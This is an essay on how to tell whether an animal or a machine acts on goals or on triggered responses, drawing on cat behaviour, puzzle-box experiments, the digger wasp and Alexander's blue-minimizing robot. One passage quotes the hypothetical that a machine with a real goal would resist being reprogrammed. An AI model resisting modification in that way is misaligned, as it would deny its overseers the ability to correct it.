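# Goal or triggered response: how to judge whether an animal or a machine has goals and concepts

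## Two explanations of a cat meowing at a door

A cat meows at a closed door until someone opens it, goes out, and before long meows at the same door to come back in. Most owners would say the cat has a goal, first to be outside and later to be inside. But the closed door might instead just trigger a meow, because people have opened the door in the past when the cat meowed. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about how to choose between explaining an animal's or a machine's behavior by a goal and explaining it by triggered responses, and researchers in artificial intelligence have more recently joined the debate. The choice matters because an animal with a goal and an animal with a trained response will do different things once the situation changes.

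### The goal and the trigger

The goal explanation is that the cat meows because it wants to be outside and thinks meowing will get it there. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives the general form, that an agent does whatever it thinks will get it what it wants. The explanation needs both the want and the thought. A cat that wanted to go out but thought meowing was useless would scratch at the frame or wait, and a cat that knew how to get a door opened but was comfortable where it was would stay on the sofa. This makes the explanation hard to test because, as Bennett points out in *How to read minds in behavior* (1991), behaviour shows what an animal wants only to someone who already knows what it thinks, and vice versa. An interpreter can therefore defend almost any claim about what the cat wants by changing the claim about what it thinks.

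The goal explanation does not require the cat to reflect on its reasons, though. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) distinguishes acting for a purpose from being aware of one's reasons as reasons, and credits infants, dogs and rats with only the first. Someone who runs to catch the last bus has a purpose, whether or not they think about why running would help.

The trigger explanation describes behavior in terms of stimuli and responses. A stimulus is anything that an animal senses and that affects what it does, such as the sight of a closed door. A response is what the animal then does. In a simple reflex, the link between them is inborn and nearly automatic, as when a puff of air on the eye causes a blink. Reflexes also play a large part in more complex behavior. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (1957), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described the Dutch physiologist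 Rudolph Magnus's work on a cat that hears a mouse, turns, runs and pounces. Magnus concluded that reflexes determine the cat's posture at every stage, including which foot takes the first step, and leave the cat to decide only whether to go after the mouse.

Skinner thought he could not answer that remaining question with reflexes, and he looked instead at the consequences of behaviour. Reinforcement is the strengthening of a response by what follows it. When a hungry pigeon in Skinner's apparatus pecked a plastic disc, a tray of grain came within reach for about four seconds, and a single delivery raised the rate of pecking. When he disconnected the tray, the rate fell back. The coloured light behind the disc only made a peck more probable, whereas a puff of air forces a blink.

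The cat's meowing can be explained in the same way as the pigeon's behaviour. At some point the cat meowed near a closed door, for whatever reason, and someone opened it. After enough repetitions, the sight of a closed door makes the cat likely to meow, whether or not it has the garden in mind. A triggered response is behaviour that a stimulus produces, through inheritance or learning, without the animal representing the outcome. The philosopher of mind Daniel Dennett (1974) argued that the deeper appeal of such explanations is that they do not beg the question. They account for sensible-looking behaviour without assuming the good sense that needs explaining.

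Cats can learn to call for a reward. *Vocalizations in the cat* (1992) trained cats to vocalise for food. Learning could begin within a few minutes, and trained cats could generally keep up two calls a minute for more than two hours. In *Operant control of vocal behavior in the cat* (1963), Molliver rewarded every twelfth meow while one signal was on and none while another was on. The cats meowed rapidly during the rewarded signal and little or not at all during the other. After he swapped the signals, their meowing came to follow the new arrangement. Neither experiment involved doors, and together they show only that the trigger explanation could be true of a given cat, because a cat that understood that calling brings food might have behaved the same way.

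An action that once had a goal can also become a triggered response. In research on learning, a habit is a learned response that persists, at least for a time, after its outcome has lost its value. For example, a person shows a habit when they walk into the kitchen and open the fridge just after eating a large dinner.

### What a watcher at home would see

Ordinary observation of the cat will not show which explanation is right, because both predict nearly the same behavior. The cat stops meowing when the door opens, either because it has what it wanted or because the stimulus has gone. It meows again from the garden, either because it has a new want or because it is looking at a closed door again. The cat brought about this second trigger by going out, and a series of such steps can look very much like a plan. The cat also meows more after a whole day indoors, which might mean that it wants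 to go out more. But Skinner's pigeons also pecked faster the hungrier they were, and he could describe this without assuming that they thought about grain.

If the cat meows only when somebody is at home, it may know that people open doors, or the person's presence may simply trigger the meowing, as Molliver's signal did. Persistence is also weak evidence of a goal. A pigeon that Skinner's colleagues had trained to peck 900 times for each reward pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours after the rewards stopped. Similarly, an owner who gives in only now and then is unintentionally training the cat to keep meowing.

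The sound of a meow at a door does not yet show that the cat is making a request about the garden. Schötz, van de Weijer and Eklund (2024), in *Context Effects on Duration, Fundamental Frequency, and Intonation*, analysed 969 meows from seven situations and found that meows at doors had a fairly level melody, while meows from cats in carriers had a falling one. They suggest that the melody reflects the cat's mental or emotional state, but want further studies to confirm this. Nicastro and Owren, in *Classification of domestic cat (Felis catus) vocalizations*, asked people to sort meows by the situation they came from. The listeners did only modestly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that meows are unspecific, mildly unpleasant sounds that attract human attention.

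At least two observations could distinguish the explanations. The simpler one is how the cat responds to another way out. While the cat is meowing at the closed door, someone opens a low window nearby, in plain view, that the cat has never used. If the cat wants to be outside, it should take this quicker route. If the closed door triggers the meow, the cat should keep meowing at it, because the door is still closed. One trial would not be decisive, since a cat may distrust a new opening or may tend to walk through any gap it sees.

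The other observation is whether the cat meows less at the door once being outside has become less attractive to it. Suppose someone carries the cat by a different route into the garden, where it meets a strange dog, and then brings it back in. Meowing at the familiar door has never led the cat to a dog. If it meows to get outside, it should meow less the next time it is at the door. If it meows only because the door has opened after past meows, it should meow as before until new experience weakens the response. Laboratory researchers call their controlled version of this test outcome devaluation. A frightened cat may stop meowing altogether, so a fair test would also check whether it still meows for its supper.

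Few owners do anything like this. Bradshaw (2012) observes that owners usually base their ideas of how clever a cat is on human concepts, many of which do not suit a carnivore.

The goal explanation adds a representation to the trigger explanation, meaning an internal state that stands for something, can do so when the thing is out of sight, and can be wrong. While still inside, the cat would need a state that stands for being outside. A concept requires more, because it is a reusable way of representing a kind of thing or a relation and does not depend on a single stimulus or serve a single response. A cat could use even a crude concept of outdoors at the back door, at the window, and at a friend's house, which it could not do if it had only linked one door with one lawn.

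### Four senses of having a goal

People who disagree about whether the cat has a goal may mean different things by "goal". Sometimes they mean only that the behaviour serves a function or a designer's purpose, as a clock serves to tell the time. Philosophers often explain the functions of living things by their history. On Ruth Millikan's view, as Butterfill describes it, an action has the function of producing some result if earlier actions of that type produced it and this explains why the action occurs now. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, prefer to ground such norms in how an organism keeps itself going. On either view, a meow could have the function of getting human attention without the cat knowing it.

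A machine's makers can also have a goal that the machine lacks. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes an imaginary robot that officials have programmed to fire at anything blue, because they expect attackers in blue uniforms. The officials' goal is to stop the attackers. According to the essay, saying that the robot has a goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world confuses levels, since the robot merely carries out a program.

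Engineers and physiologists arrived at a stricter sense of the word during the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if one may interpret it as directed at a final condition. They looked to negative feedback for the mechanism, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour according to the remaining error. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. On their definition, a torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement isn't directed at a final condition, even though someone designed it for a purpose. A snake striking at a frog has a goal, but it moves too fast for anything it sees on the way to correct the strike.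 Some feedback also involves prediction. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

The definition removed an old worry that purpose would require a future state to cause a present movement, because in feedback control the present error causes the movement. The definition also covers cases far simpler than a cat. *The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to a book on the dangers of advanced AI, describes a household thermostat built from a strip of two metals. The strip bends as the temperature changes, switching on the heater below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F, which keeps the house between those limits in most weather. A cat that meows whenever the door is closed and stops when it opens is like the thermostat in this respect. Showing that the cat's behavior involves feedback control therefore doesn't establish whether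 the cat has a goal or a triggered response, since both explanations allow for it.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes how an observer can predict something's behaviour by taking the intentional stance towards it. The observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This works well for people and most mammals, and to some extent for clams, chess computers and thermostats. Dennett rules out trivial cases with the example of a lectern. Describing the lectern as wanting to stay exactly where it is predicts its behaviour perfectly but adds nothing, because everyone already knew it would stay put. He maintains that where the stance does give new predictions, its success is an objective fact about the system, even though an observer is free not to adopt it.

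The most demanding sense is goal representation: something inside the system stands for an outcome and helps to select actions because they lead to it. Deep Blue, the chess computer that IBM built to beat Garry Kasparov, comes close to a clear case. It searched through possible moves and the positions they led to, and chose accordingly. (Its engineers wanted fame and promotion, and those goals were theirs alone.)

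A thermostat has a goal in some of these senses but not in others. It serves its designer's purpose, it is under feedback control, and the intentional stance predicts its behavior to a small extent. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, the heater will keep running while the house grows unbearable, because nothing in the device predicts what heating should do, compares that with what happens, or looks for something else to try. Even if the setting on the dial represents a temperature, it was the engineer, not the thermostat, who selected heating because it leads to warmth.

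Bennett concludes from cases like this that if a single physical mechanism accounts for all the behaviour that seemed to call for a goal, the goal explanation is false, however convenient it may be. He says the same of a chameleon catching flies, if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement controls every strike. It is easy to mistake such a mechanism for a goal in living things. In *Dennett's Ark*, Johnson-Laird describes a paramecium, a single-celled organism that bumps into an obstacle, reverses its beating hairs and swims off another way. He remarks that it is natural to suppose the paramecium has represented the obstacle and decided on a new course.

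Most tests that researchers have devised for animals and machines look for goal representation. Dennett denies that this is the only sense of having a goal that counts. In his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system that the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail, and internal representations come in afterwards to explain how the system does this. He thinks the difference between a thermostat and a person is large, but one of degree. A plain thermostat has no concept of heat, since the same device could just as well control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If it also had eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, its internal states would fit fewer other jobs. With enough additions like these, it would become reasonable to say that those states are about the warmth of the room.

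Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), they conclude that neither watching a system's behaviour nor examining its internal states can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if they are right about the label, whether the cat goes through the window is still a matter of fact. Dennett's position and the more demanding one also agree in practice here, because the intentional stance would poorly predict the behaviour of a cat that ignored every new way out.

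None of this settles whether the cat is conscious. *How Cats Learn*, a veterinary guide, describes cats that have felt a needle's pinch so often that seeing the needle triggers a protective emotional response. This is a clear case of a triggered response, but the cat may well feel afraid. Deep Blue chose chess moves by the positions they would lead to, and hardly anyone takes that as evidence that it felt anything about winning.

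## Write the simplest triggered account first

Testing whether the cat wants to be outside requires a rival explanation specific enough to be wrong. "It has just learned to do that" is too vague, because it fits whatever the cat does next. A usable triggered account lists the stimuli that matter to the animal, the response each one produces, and how the animal inherited or learned each link. The writer must then work through the list one step at a time, using nothing else, to check whether it produces the behaviour.

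### Four rules for the cat

Four rules are enough for a cat that meows to go out and later meows to come in:

| Rule | Stimulus | Response | Where the link comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A closed door just ahead, with a person in sight or earshot | Meow | Learned: people have opened doors after meows |
| 2 | An open door just ahead | Walk through | Inborn, or learned early |
| 3 | Fresh smells | Wander about and sniff | Inborn; fades as the smells become familiar |
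| 4 | No fresh smells | Walk to the nearest door | Learned: doors have led to food, people and fresh smells |

The last column is guesswork for any particular cat, though none of the guesses is far-fetched.

Suppose the cat starts indoors. Nothing in the room smells new, so it walks to the back door (rule 4). The closed door and the owner at the kitchen table trigger a meow (rule 1). The owner gets up and opens the door, the cat walks through (rule 2), and the smells of the garden draw it away (rule 3) while the owner shuts the door. Half an hour later the garden no longer smells new, so the cat walks to the nearest door, which is the same one from the outside, and meows again. By then somebody has been cooking, so the kitchen smells new and the cycle can start over.

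This is a triggered loop, a chain in which each response brings about the stimulus for the next, so the whole sequence looks purposeful. One link is a person opening the door. None of the four rules refers to inside or outside, and the same rules apply on both sides of the door. A visitor would still say the cat wanted to go out and then changed its mind.

Running through the list can also show that a rule is missing. Suppose the list had no rule about smells, and the cat went to the nearest door whenever it had nothing else to do. As soon as the owner let it out and shut the door, it would turn round and meow to come back in, and it would keep going in and out all evening. That list can't explain a cat that stays out for half an hour, so it needs another rule.

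Rule 1 also needs a learning history. A simple formula for one is

V ← V + a(r − V)

where V is the strength of the response, r is the reward that followed this particular meow, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far a single experience moves V. Take a = 0.2, let every opened door count as r = 1, and start with V at 0. The first rewarded meow raises V to 0.2. The second adds a fifth of the remaining 0.8, which gives 0.36. V is about 0.67 after five rewarded meows and about 0.89 after ten. (In general it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ after n of them.) If the household then stops opening the door, r is 0 and V loses a fifth of its value with every wasted meow, so that it falls to about 0.46 after three and 0.10 after ten.

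V reflects how rewarding meowing at the door has been, but not what the reward was, so nothing in V stands for a garden. A lawn and a bowl of tuna would produce the same V if each counted as the same r. The account is a triggered one because the reward changes the strength of the link when it arrives, and the cat does not have to represent the reward the next time.

The formula does not explain everything that trained animals do, however. The pigeon that earned one reward for every 900 pecks kept pecking long after the rewards stopped. With a = 0.2, the strength added by a reward would fall below a hundredth of its value within 21 unrewarded pecks. A much smaller a would slow the loss, but V would then stay around 1/900, which is a weak response. Keeping the triggered account therefore means adding to it, perhaps by treating a long run of pecks as one response or by letting a long wait become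 part of the stimulus. The same problem arises with the cat whose owner only sometimes gives in. According to the formula, that cat's meowing should be weaker and fade sooner than the meowing of a cat that always gets its way. The account to write down is the simplest one that produces what the animal does, and it may be fairly complicated.

### Latches, gates and puzzle boxes

In *Animal Intelligence* (1882), Romanes passed on reports of cats that opened latched doors. In the best known, the cat jumped up, hung from the handle by one forepaw, pressed the latch with the other and pushed against the doorpost with its hind legs. Romanes concluded that such cats have a definite idea of how a door works. But the people who sent in these reports had mostly seen the finished performance, not how the cat came to do it. The reports were also a biased sample, because few people write to a naturalist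 about a cat that fails to open a door.

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan describes how his fox terrier Tony let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of an iron gate, lifting it, and waiting for the gate to swing open. Morgan had watched the habit develop from the beginning. On early outings, Tony ran up and down a low wall and pushed his head out between the upright bars in different places for three or four minutes at a time. He seemed to be looking at the road rather than trying to reach it. Eventually he happened to put his head out under the latch. He pulled it back and had begun to look out somewhere else when he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted through. A passer-by who saw only the later behavior would have thought that Tony had worked out a means to an end.

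From then on Morgan waited at the gate and left the latch to the dog. Tony put his head in the wrong places less and less often, but he needed about a dozen outings, over nearly three weeks, before he went straight to the latch. Morgan thought this was slow because looking at the road had so little to do with getting onto it. In a retelling that *Animal Cognition* reproduces, he asks how the dog learned the trick and says he could answer because someone had watched carefully. His own rule was not to invoke a higher mental process where a lower one suffices, so he could not credit Tony with a general idea of means and ends.

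One of Morgan's students described a Scottish staghound that was often shut out of its yard. It scratched the door from top to bottom until a paw struck the handle and the latch rose, and after about three years its aim had still not improved. The learning formula can fit both dogs, depending on what one counts as the response. If the reward strengthens "scratch the door", the staghound will keep scratching the whole door, but if it strengthens "head under the latch", Tony will get faster. The formula does not determine which response the reward strengthens, so a triggered account has to specify it.

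The lower process that Morgan had in mind was simpler than reasoning but still richer than a triggered response in the sense used here. In his example, a dog chased a rabbit along a curved shrubbery nearly every morning, and the rabbit always escaped down the same drain. One day the dog started the rabbit, ran straight to the drain and caught it there. Morgan explained this by association: the rabbit called up the idea of the drain. L. T. Hobhouse, a contemporary who also experimented on animals, objected that the idea of the drain was not enough, because the dog wanted to catch the rabbit. It needed the idea that the rabbit was about to be at the drain. Morgan replied that this was just what he had meant by an expectation drawn from experience. If so, his dog represents an outcome and acts on it, and he denies only that it analyses the relation between the curved and straight routes.

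The same applies to Tony. Morgan says without hesitation that Tony wanted to get into the road, where he could harass cats and meet other dogs. Morgan had watched the trick develop, so he had good evidence that Tony did not understand the latch. But this did not show whether Tony, after a dozen outings, was lifting the latch in order to get out.

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, studied the question indoors and explained the animals' behavior without appealing to expectation. In experiments he published in 1898, which Morgan describes, he shut hungry cats, and a dog or two, in wooden cages about twenty inches long, fifteen wide and twelve high, with food in sight outside. An animal could open the door by pulling a loop of cord, pressing a lever or stepping on a platform, though some cages required two or more such acts. A new cat clawed about until it happened to claw the right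 thing. On Thorndike's account, the pleasure of getting out stamped in the impulse that had worked, and the others gradually died away, until the sight of the inside of the box was enough to set off the right movement. He concluded that the cat had learned a direct link between a situation and an impulse to act, with no idea of the outcome in between.

Thorndike plotted how long each escape took. The times fell unevenly, with some slow escapes among the quick ones, until the cat got out almost at once. He argued that a cat that had suddenly understood what the loop did would have shown a sudden and lasting drop. The gradual fall fits the learning formula, in which each success closes only part of the gap, but it also fits a cat that wants to get out from the first minute and slowly learns which movement works. The cat has little chance of insight anyway if it can't see from inside the box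 how a cord connects to a bolt.

Thorndike opened one cage whenever the cat inside licked or scratched itself. The cats learned to do this, though they could not have worked out why licking should open a door. Over repeated trials, the lick also shrank to a vestige. The triggered account explains the learning well because it doesn't require the cat to understand a mechanism, and here there was none to understand. But if reward merely stamps in whatever movement came before it, that doesn't explain why the lick shrank. The account needs something extra, such as a penalty for effort, to produce a smaller movement than the one the cat began with.

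### The cats that rubbed against the pole

In a 1946 study of cats in puzzle boxes, Edwin Guthrie and George Horton used an even simpler account, which left out reward. Guthrie thought that an animal repeats in a situation whatever it last did there, and that it learns to do so from a single occasion. Escape preserves the cat's last movement because it takes the cat out of the box before it can do anything else there. Guthrie and Horton filmed the cats and traced the frame in which each one tripped the release. A cat often took nearly the same pose in escape after escape, though different cats took quite different poses. Guthrie and Horton saw this as the repetition that the theory predicted.

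Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, tested whether Guthrie's rule would get a cat out of a box by simulating a cat in a cage of 20 by 20 squares. The model cat moved at random in a square it had never visited, and repeated its last move there when it returned. It nearly always ended up going in circles and never got out. Lewis thinks neither Guthrie nor his critics fully appreciated this during their decades of controversy, presumably because none of them could run the rule on a computer.

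Lewis made a small repair by letting the model cat ignore its stored move one time in twenty, and it then always escaped eventually. Over 50 simulated cats, the median first escape took about 19,000 moves and the median twentieth about 250, when the minimum was 34. A second version used only nearby squares to make two corrections, undoing moves that led straight back to the previous square and sometimes cutting a corner the other way. From the eleventh escape onward, its median was 34 moves. In an individual run, the number of moves varied widely for the first half dozen trials and then settled, much as in Thorndike's curves. The model has no reward, map or representation of being outside, yet it produces the curve that people have interpreted as a cat learning how to get what it wants.

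The simulation also counts against one of Guthrie's arguments. The experimenter puts the cat back in the box for every trial, so later responses can overwrite the cat's final movements before escape as easily as any others. In Lewis's first model, a typical run of five moves late in the escape recurred on about 13 of 30 trials, compared with 17 for a run that came 40 moves earlier.

Guthrie's cats may instead have been greeting people. In many of the trials, the release was an upright rod, and the cats escaped by rubbing against it. In 1979 Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard argued that this rubbing was a greeting, which cats direct at people they can see and perform on whatever upright object is nearby. The cats could see people from the box. If so, they had not learned to rub, either through reward or by repeating what they had done once, and they would have rubbed against the rod even if it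 had opened nothing. Other psychologists took up the paper eagerly, and one was surprised that anyone who knew cats could have made Guthrie's mistake.

Lewis thinks they went too far. Guthrie and Horton wanted to show that each cat repeats the details of its own behaviour, and the cats did rub in individual ways. In many trials the release was a beam of light, which a cat cannot rub against, and each cat still had its own consistent pose. This fairly defends the claim about repetition. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the cats had learned the rubbing in the box, because a shared habit of greeting people explains the rubbing better.

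Moore and Stuttard's explanation is also a triggered one, but the stimulus is a person instead of the inside of a box. Guthrie assumed as little about the cats' minds as anyone has, and he was still wrong about why many of them touched the rod. A triggered account can name the wrong stimulus or mistake an inborn response for a learned one, so it deserves as much suspicion as an account of what the animal wants. For the cat at the back door, the owner's presence belongs on the list of stimuli. Perhaps some of the meowing is directed at the owner and has little to do with the door.

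### The goose and the wasp

Some sequences need hardly any learning. When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she reaches out, hooks her bill over it and rolls it back between her legs. In the 1930s, the zoologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen took the egg away after a goose had begun. She kept drawing her bill back to the nest, but without the small sideways movements that keep a real egg from slipping away. Feedback from the egg therefore guides the sideways movements, but the pull toward the nest, once started, continues without the egg. Someone who had seen only successful retrievals might think the goose kept pulling because the egg had not yet reached the nest.

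The simplest way to explain an inherited sequence is a chain of reflexes, in which each act sets off the next. In *Operant Behavior*, Staddon writes out such a chain for *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond animal. When irritating particles drift into its mouth, it bends away, and if they keep coming, it reverses its beating hairs to drive them off. If this fails, it contracts into its tube and waits, and as a last resort it breaks loose and swims off. In this chain, the animal repeats each act until it has done enough of it, then goes on to the next. These four links produce behavior that looks like someone trying easy remedies before drastic ones.

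Staddon does not believe the acts form a chain. A chain stops if something prevents one of its links, so you can test for one by blocking an act and seeing whether the next still occurs. Nobody had to intervene here, because the biologist H. S. Jennings had already noticed in 1906 that the animal sometimes reverses its hairs before it has bent away. Staddon prefers an account in which each act has its own threshold for irritation and becomes harder to set off the longer it continues. The act that takes the least effort comes first because it has the lowest threshold, and more demanding acts take over as it becomes harder to set off. Both accounts rely on triggers and give nearly the same sequence, so ruling out the chain does not rule out every triggered account.

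The digger wasp *Sphex* is the most famous example of a chain of triggered responses, and the most badly reported. The wasp paralyses a cricket for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. In the version that philosophers and computer scientists tell, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside. She brings it back to the threshold and goes in alone again, and she repeats this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, once forty times in a row.

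Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who reported it in 1879. Fabre did repeat the trick forty times on one wasp, and she was still falling for it when he stopped. But in another colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three rounds and dragged it straight in. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in another place, he found wasps that fell for the trick every time. Fabre, who believed that instincts were fixed, treated the wasps that changed their behaviour as the exception without explaining why.

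The evidence since then has stayed mixed. George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists, tried the test on one wasp of a related species. She pulled her grasshopper straight in on the fifth round one day, after four removals the next, and after seven on the last day. In the largest study that Keijzer found, Jane Brockmann (1985) tested 31 wasps, moving the prey to up to fifteen positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke the loop, five gave up looking for their prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

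As people retold the story, they left out the mixed results. A popular 1931 biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells described Fabre's forty repetitions and, in the same paragraph, the Peckhams' wasp that changed its behaviour. According to Keijzer, the engineer Dean Wooldridge probably took the anecdote from this book for his 1963 book on the brain. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' wasp. He also left out Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then quoted Wooldridge to a large audience, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks clever.

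Going back into the burrow each time somebody moves the cricket may also have a use, which would make it less stupid than it looks. Walter Teschner, who tested several kinds of digger wasp in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them go into the burrow to turn round, so a wasp that skips the visit has to learn a new way of positioning herself. In one species, the wasps that turned inside still stopped repeating the visit after three or four rounds. Brockmann thought that the visit keeps prey from getting stuck when the wasp pulls it in backwards.

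Keijzer's correction does not show that the wasp plans, because a response that weakens a little with each repetition, as in Staddon's account of *Stentor*, would also let her leave the loop after four rounds or fifteen, without any representation of a cricket safely underground. The wasps that changed their behaviour show only that a rigid chain does not describe the whole species. There is better evidence of something more than a chain in another digger wasp, which the Dutch ethologist Gerard Baerends studied around 1940. She looks after several nests at once and visits each before hunting for it. Baerends changed the number of caterpillars in plaster nests and found that what the wasp met on a single inspection affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. A chain of responses to present stimuli cannot explain this unless the inspection leaves a lasting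 state in the wasp. That state need not represent an outcome, but the list of rules has to include it.

### The robot that shoots at blue

There is always some doubt about what rules an animal follows, so *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (Scott Alexander, 2011) describes an invented machine and gives its whole program. The robot moves forward a set distance, sweeps its camera round and averages the colours in the picture. If the blue value passes a threshold, it stops, fires its laser at the blue part of the scene, and moves on. Someone watching would conclude that the robot exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Alexander suggests that the robot itself would conclude the same if it had a human-level intelligence in a side module that could learn about the robot only by observing what it did.

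He then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of the projector. Every time the robot enters the room, it fires through the hologram, which has no effect, and leaves the projector alone. A machine that wanted less blue would destroy the projector. Explaining holograms to the side module makes no difference, because the firing depends only on the camera.

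Next, someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot does nothing to stop them unless they are wearing blue. Afterwards it does not correct for the lens, so it shoots at yellow things. The intelligent module would notice that it was failing at what it took to be its mission, and might be horrified, but it could not change what the robot shoots at.

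Someone could still say the robot has a goal by redefining that goal, for instance as minimizing whatever looks blue to its present camera, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting, which means drawing a curve that passes through every past data point but predicts nothing. He concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility-maximizer chooses actions by how much value it expects from their results.

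He is right about this robot, at least on goal representation. Nothing in the program represents a world with less blue in it or what the laser will do. People draw two further conclusions from examples like this, but neither follows.

### Why a possible mechanism is not yet an explanation

Showing that triggers could produce a behaviour doesn't show that they do. Alexander could reason from the program to the behaviour because he had written the program, but nobody has read the cat's program. The four rules above would make the cat go out and later come in, but so would wanting to go out and later wanting to come in. Guthrie's explanation of the rubbing cats was also possible, but that didn't make it correct. Lewis says his own simulation can show what a set of ideas can produce, but cannot establish that the ideas describe what happens in animals.

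A machine can have a goal even if its behavior can be described completely in mechanical terms. One of the first replies to Alexander objected that denying the robot a goal because it runs a program is like denying it a goal because it consists of atoms. Deep Blue also ran a program, and that program contained positions, moves and what each move would lead to. The case against the blue-shooting robot having a goal rests on what its program contains, not on the fact that it runs one. Alexander came close to conceding this in his answer, since the machine he described there as having a goal would also run a program. He wrote that a machine that really had the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive.

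Another commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagined a robot that behaves in the same way but does have a goal. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and prefers a grid with no blue cells. It too will fire at the hologram again and again, because it predicts that this will work. Firing at the hologram therefore does not show whether a robot lacks a goal or has a goal and a bad model of the world. Bennett's difficulty about wants and thoughts applies to robots too. Explaining holograms to the robot would be a better test, provided the explanation reached the part that chooses what to shoot. The explanation could change the target of a robot with a richer model than the grid, but not that of Alexander's robot, which has no model to change.

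Another commenter defended the robot's goal using control theory, the engineering of systems that hold some quantity near a set value. The commenter argued that in the surroundings it was designed for, the robot controls the number of blue objects. The set value is zero, any blue object is an error, and firing removes the error. On this view, a hologram is a disturbance too strong for the system, but the robot is still a control system. Alexander answered that the program looked to him like a plain stimulus and response, with seeing blue as the stimulus and firing the laser as the response. For the commenter, the surroundings complete the loop, because shooting blue things there destroys them. The same is true of a thermostat, though someone who looked only at the device would think it was a switch that responds to heat.

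The reply is correct about feedback control, but it doesn't address Alexander's claim that the robot doesn't pick its actions for their results. Both sides expect the robot to fire at the hologram and, with the lens on, at yellow things. The reply is useful in showing that a list of triggers is incomplete without a description of the world the responses act on. For example, the four rules for the cat produce no cycle in a house where nobody opens the door.

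A later essay, *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* (2021), asks what we would say if the robot had learned to shoot by getting rewards for blasting blue objects. It would then seem to be a poorly designed blue-minimizer. The training history shows what the trainers wanted, but it doesn't put a representation of that outcome inside the robot, just as the formula for V doesn't put a representation of the garden inside the cat. Reward can strengthen a bare link between blue and firing, or it can build something that predicts what firing will do, so we have to find out which it did.

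Triggers can explain some of people's routine behaviour better than goals do. When a commuter signals before an exit, the usual explanation is a chain of goals: to warn other drivers, to take the exit, to reach the office, to earn money. A chain of triggers could also explain it. A workday morning sets off the drive, the familiar stretch of motorway sets off the move into the exit lane, and changing lanes sets off the hand on the indicator. Now suppose that on a Saturday he sets out to see a friend who lives several exits further on, but finds himself turning into the street where he works. The triggers explain this mistake well, but his goal of seeing the friend doesn't.

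When the driver notices his mistake, he swears, turns round and drives to the friend's house. Triggers can explain this too, if noticing a mistake is a stimulus and making a plan and following it is a learned routine that certain situations set off. That may well be true of people. But if the routine consists of picturing where one wants to be and choosing the road that leads there, the triggered account now includes a goal representation and no longer competes with the goal explanation. Anyone writing the simplest triggered account should therefore check that no stimulus on the list is really an expected outcome, and that no response is defined as "whatever would bring that outcome about".

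## Decide how much evidence a goal needs

Suppose the four rules for the cat fit everything its owner has seen, and wanting to be outside fits equally well. The owner could accept the rules because they assume less of the cat, accept the goal because cats and people have a lot in common, or wait for better evidence. Psychology teachers have long taught students to favour the rules, usually citing Morgan as the authority.

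### Morgan's canon and his reasons for it

Morgan wrote in 1894 that we should never interpret an action as the work of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the work of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". Psychologists call this rule Morgan's canon. Steward (2018) explains in *Morgan's Canon* that he put instinct at the bottom of the scale, intelligence (his word for learning from practical experience) in the middle, and reason at the top. Everything on the scale was mental, so he was not recommending reflexes or brain chemistry over psychology, though some of his successors read him that way. Steward adds that he meant the canon for kinds of behaviour, such as web-spinning in spiders, and not for explaining a single act.

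Morgan argued from evolution. He imagined a human mind with three faculties, from low to high, and described three ways a dog's mind might compare with it. The dog might match us in the lowest faculty, fall somewhat short in the middle one and lack the highest. It might have all three, each reduced in the same proportion. Or each faculty might be stronger or weaker than ours independently of the others, with the highest perhaps missing. Morgan expected the third pattern, because natural selection would build up whichever faculties helped a species survive. He also thought it the hardest to work with, since an observer can't infer what the dog's mind is like by subtracting something from a human one. If higher faculties grew out of lower ones, some animals may not have reached them, so he thought an observer should not assume a higher faculty without good reason.

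He considered the objection that it is often simpler to say that the dog reasons. He agreed that it often is, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He pointed out that a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than long ages of erosion. His reply is a problem for the many people who now cite the canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable when other things are equal. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes this as the dominant reading today.

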